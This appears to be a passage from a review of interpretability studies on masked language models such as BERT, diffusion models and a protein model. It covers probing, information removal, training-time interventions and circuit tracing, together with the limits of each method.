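| Grammatical role | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Type of name, if any | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
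| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest comparison is between the 12 parts of speech and the start of a phrase. Probes identified both with about 85% accuracy, but removing the part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while removing the start of a phrase lowered it by less than one. So how easily a probe can identify a property is a poor guide to how much the property matters for predicting words. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing a property, in a version of the experiment with the words visible. This adds little evidence, since a correlation over six properties could easily be close to zero by chance.

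The row for grammatical role shows why the control is necessary. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7%, and random removal produced exactly the same fall. The procedure had removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so nothing was left. BERT presumably then gave the same answer at every blank and was right whenever that word was the missing one.

Losing part-of-speech information affected some words more than others. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, but on words like "the" and "a" it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". People who check predictions by hand mostly hide nouns, so they are testing the words for which this information matters least.

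The researchers acknowledge limits to the method. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, and in some tests part of what they deleted from one layer reappeared in a later one. It may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check this, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, higher than before the removal, because the true part of speech of a hidden word is itself a clue. With grammatical role, it reached only 20.5%, so the removal had taken out much more than grammatical role.

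Removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time also affected masked and visible words differently. Predictions for masked words worsened most around layer 3 and at layer 12, and those for visible words at layer 11. Analyses of unmasked sentences, such as Liu and Wu's, may therefore be a poor guide to how BERT predicts a masked word.

### How grammatical heads appear in training

A researcher can also intervene while the model is still learning. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the smaller BERT from scratch three times and examined snapshots from each run. At each snapshot, they derived a rough grammatical tree from the attention weights and compared it with linguists' trees for newspaper articles. They also measured accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

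In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. As the fall began, the trees suddenly became much more accurate, because heads that follow grammatical links had formed. The trees then stopped improving while the loss kept falling, and shortly afterwards BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. This order suggests that the model needs the heads before it can get the grammar right. But the timing could be a coincidence, and across training runs, models with more accurate trees weren't better at grammar.

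To test for cause, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here *D*(*i*) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word *i*, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

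| Training | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Average score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Grammatical attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
| Grammatical attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |

With the penalty in place throughout training, the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy did not occur. This is stronger evidence than results from switching off heads in a finished model, because the network could have learned a substitute during training. It did learn a partial one, since its 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The seven-point gap is also only about twice its standard error.

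The penalty also blocks information about meaning. In one of the researchers' examples, "builds" and "ugly" are the words grammatically linked to "nests", and they are also the best clues to its meaning. A model that can't attend to them directly loses both kinds of information. Some of these heads seem to be necessary for part of BERT's grammar, but rewarding grammatical attention didn't improve BLiMP scores and made the model much worse at predicting words.

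The penalised models also had an early drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. They suggest that early suppression makes a model use the whole text regardless of how close each word is to the blank. Three thousand steps of suppression produced a slightly better model than ordinary training, but the advantage later faded. After much longer suppression, the grammatical heads no longer formed in the usual burst, even when the researchers lifted the penalty.

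Anyone who checks a model by hand during training should therefore record the step. At 15,000 steps, a model like this one might already predict "teeth" after "dentist", and the checker could reasonably think it was nearly finished, although its grammatical heads had not yet formed. A failure on "The dogs that chased the cat [were] tired" at that point would also be weak evidence about the finished model. It would be better to run one fixed set of blanks, including some that depend on agreement, on every snapshot. The step numbers won't apply to other models, because they depend on the data, the model and the amount of text in each step. But the late appearance of grammar fits the evidence that masked models learn simple interactions before complex ones.

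### How a masked diffusion model copies

A circuit is a set of internal parts that together produce some behaviour. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) traced one that recovers a hidden word from a repeated passage. They trained small attention-only masked diffusion models with one to three layers, and matching next-word models. The test text was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. When some tokens were masked in one copy, the model could find the answers only in the other.

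Two-layer models learned to do this abruptly, somewhere between 8,000 and 24,000 steps, and one-layer models never learned it. Repetition raised the log probability of the right token by 4.13 on average when the intact copy came first and by 4.07 when it came second. Both increases multiply the probability by about 60.

In the first layer of the circuit, one head brings information about the token to the left of the mask, and another brings information about the token to the right. In the second layer, other heads attend to a position elsewhere in the text with the same neighbours and copy its token. When Catruna and Radoi removed either first-layer head from one model, its score fell from 3.6 to about 1.5. They also built texts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing the head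 for one side shifted the prediction towards the other side's answer.

The masked models were better at copying than the next-word models only when they could see both sides of the mask. When they could see only the nearby text on the left, they scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the next-word models. The score was 2.28 when one neighbour on each side matched and 4.29 when two did, and longer matches added almost nothing. This suggests that, in a hand check, a model is most likely to copy a repeated word when the words right beside it are repeated too. But the tests used random tokens, which have no meaning, and the researchers didn't test whether larger models use the same circuit on ordinary text.

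The same study tested whether models encode how much of a text is masked and whether they use that information. A probe could predict how much of the whole text was masked from the vector at a single position, although the model was never given that number. When the researchers kept the words near a blank fixed and masked more of the distant ones, the model's predictions became less certain. They then patched the part of the vector that encoded the amount of masking from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. This alone produced on average about 40% of the loss of certainty, although the figure ranged from 13% to 88% between models. Patching in a random direction of the same size had little effect. Masking many context words at once may therefore change a prediction partly by changing the model's estimate of how much of the text is masked.

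### When a next-word model becomes a masked one

To see whether conversion changes how a model reaches its answers, Kong and colleagues compared two converted models with the next-word models they came from: Dream with Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2. They used only examples that both models in a pair got right. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 most important in each model.

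Two of the four tasks need only the preceding text. In one, the model completes a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name. In the other, it names a year later than a given one. The remaining two tasks, building a sum that reaches a target number and filling in a missing passage, depend on text or constraints that come later. The table shows approximately how many connections the two models share, calculated from the study's measure of overlap.

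| Task | Pair | Shared connections out of 1,000 | Average layer before conversion | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Qwen2.5/Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5/Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Target number | Qwen2.5/Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Target number | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
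| Missing passage | Qwen2.5/Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing passage | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps much of the old circuitry for tasks where the preceding text is enough and reorganises it for tasks that need the whole text. The location of the computation supports this well. In both pairs of models, computation for the last two tasks moved about ten layers earlier, while computation for the names task moved slightly later. The shared connections support it less well, because those of Qwen2.5 and Dream overlap more on missing passages than on names.

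Removing the shared connections cut accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of random unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The shared connections therefore matter, but the top 1,000 connections aren't a complete circuit. Conversion changed both the training data and the training task, so the study doesn't show that masking alone caused the reorganisation. The models were both correct on the target number task only about 20% of the time, so the results describe a fairly small set of successes.

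### A protein model's default answer

Almost all proteins start with the amino acid methionine when a cell makes them. If the first amino acid is masked, the protein model ESM2-8M nearly always predicts methionine, which looks like biological knowledge. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) investigates how the model makes this prediction.

They first gave the model 500 proteins whose recorded sequences don't start with methionine, and it still predicted methionine for most of them. It also did so for shuffled proteins and random strings. In a mixed set of 63 sequences, the only exceptions were six long repeats of a single amino acid. When a chain of alanines followed the mask, the model switched from methionine to alanine once the chain was about nine or ten long. Up to that point, the score for alanine rose steadily while the score for methionine hardly changed.

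One head in the last layer is responsible for most of the effect. It takes a signal for methionine from the marker that opens every sequence, and without this head the prediction failed in about 65% of sequences. Several earlier heads supply the information that the mask is in the first position.

The full model never predicted methionine at the internal positions tested, but when the researchers isolated the circuit from the rest of the network, it predicted methionine at 41% of them. This suggests that the circuit can be active at internal positions, but other circuits in the full model normally outweigh it.

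The model's predictions on the 500 proteins had already shown that it follows a default, which is sensible because the rest of the sequence may contain no sign of an exception. The internal work shows that the model follows this default whenever the evidence from the rest of the sequence is weak. A confident "the" from BERT could also be a default, and its probability alone wouldn't show whether the context supported the word or just contained too little evidence for a better one.

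### Objections to internal evidence

An old objection is that attention patterns may be side effects. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to how information flows, and some researchers have disguised a model's weights without harming its performance. Chen and colleagues compare such patterns to the human chin, which may have no function of its own, but in their training experiment, preventing the pattern changed what the model could do. Jedryszek and Crook cut only the link between the methionine head and the opening marker, which did nearly as much damage as removing the whole head. These results don't cover heads that nobody has tested in this way, including most of the heads whose grids resemble grammar.

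Interventions have problems too. Switching off a part may give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail even if it never relied on that part for the task. A part could also be a useless leftover from early training, yet be so entangled with the rest that removing it does harm. Catruna and Radoi reduced this risk by replacing a head's output with its average on other texts instead of setting it to zero, and Elazar's and Kong's teams did so by comparing each removal with a random one of the same size. A random removal is an imperfect control, though, because the directions or connections that matter for one property often matter for others.

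The hardest objection to answer is that an explanation may hold only for the inputs tested. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied how models complete a sentence with the right name and found that the circuits fall into groups according to how the sentence is built. The same heads can receive different signals in different groups. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that some models have compact circuits that stay the same across inputs, while others have diffuse ones that vary with the input and resist targeted removal. The diffuse circuits occurred in models with standard multi-head attention, which BERT also uses, although the study didn't test masked models.

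Explanations based on learned features can be especially fragile. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders used to interpret next-word models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. The overlap averaged 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.78 for a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical lists. Paraphrasing the whole sentence lowered these averages to 0.13 and 0.54.

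Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing one word with a synonym also changed the predicted next word 21% of the time, though dictionary synonyms are often poor substitutes in context. Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder to follow GPT-2 much more closely under such changes, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. The practical response is to test an explanation on sentences that differ in form from those that produced it, and the same test is useful when checking predictions by hand.

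### Choosing the behaviour to explain

An intervention has to affect some prediction, so the researcher needs to choose the prediction first. If the researcher masks "teeth" in "The dentist examined her teeth", even a flawless analysis can at most show how BERT predicts that word from the rest of the sentence, and not how it handles subjects and verbs.

A useful test also needs a contrast. Kong's team compared each text with a version that kept the masks in place but changed the visible words so that the right answer was different. Catruna and Radoi compared repeated tokens with tokens that didn't repeat. In both cases, the contrast determined which behavior the circuit could explain. If the altered texts had also differed in length or punctuation, some of the parts Kong's team found might have been responding to those differences.

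Such contrasts come from hand checks and benchmarks, which can also show when there is little to trace. In Ettinger's robin sentences, which test negation, "not" made little difference to BERT-large's top guesses, so an intervention would have hardly anything to explain. The sentence about quitting smoking is more promising, because BERT-large got it right. A researcher who traced that success might find parts of the network that reverse the meaning of "easy", or might find only that the model had learned a familiar remark about cigarettes. To tell these apart, the researcher would need new sentences with "not" that people seldom write but BERT still gets right.
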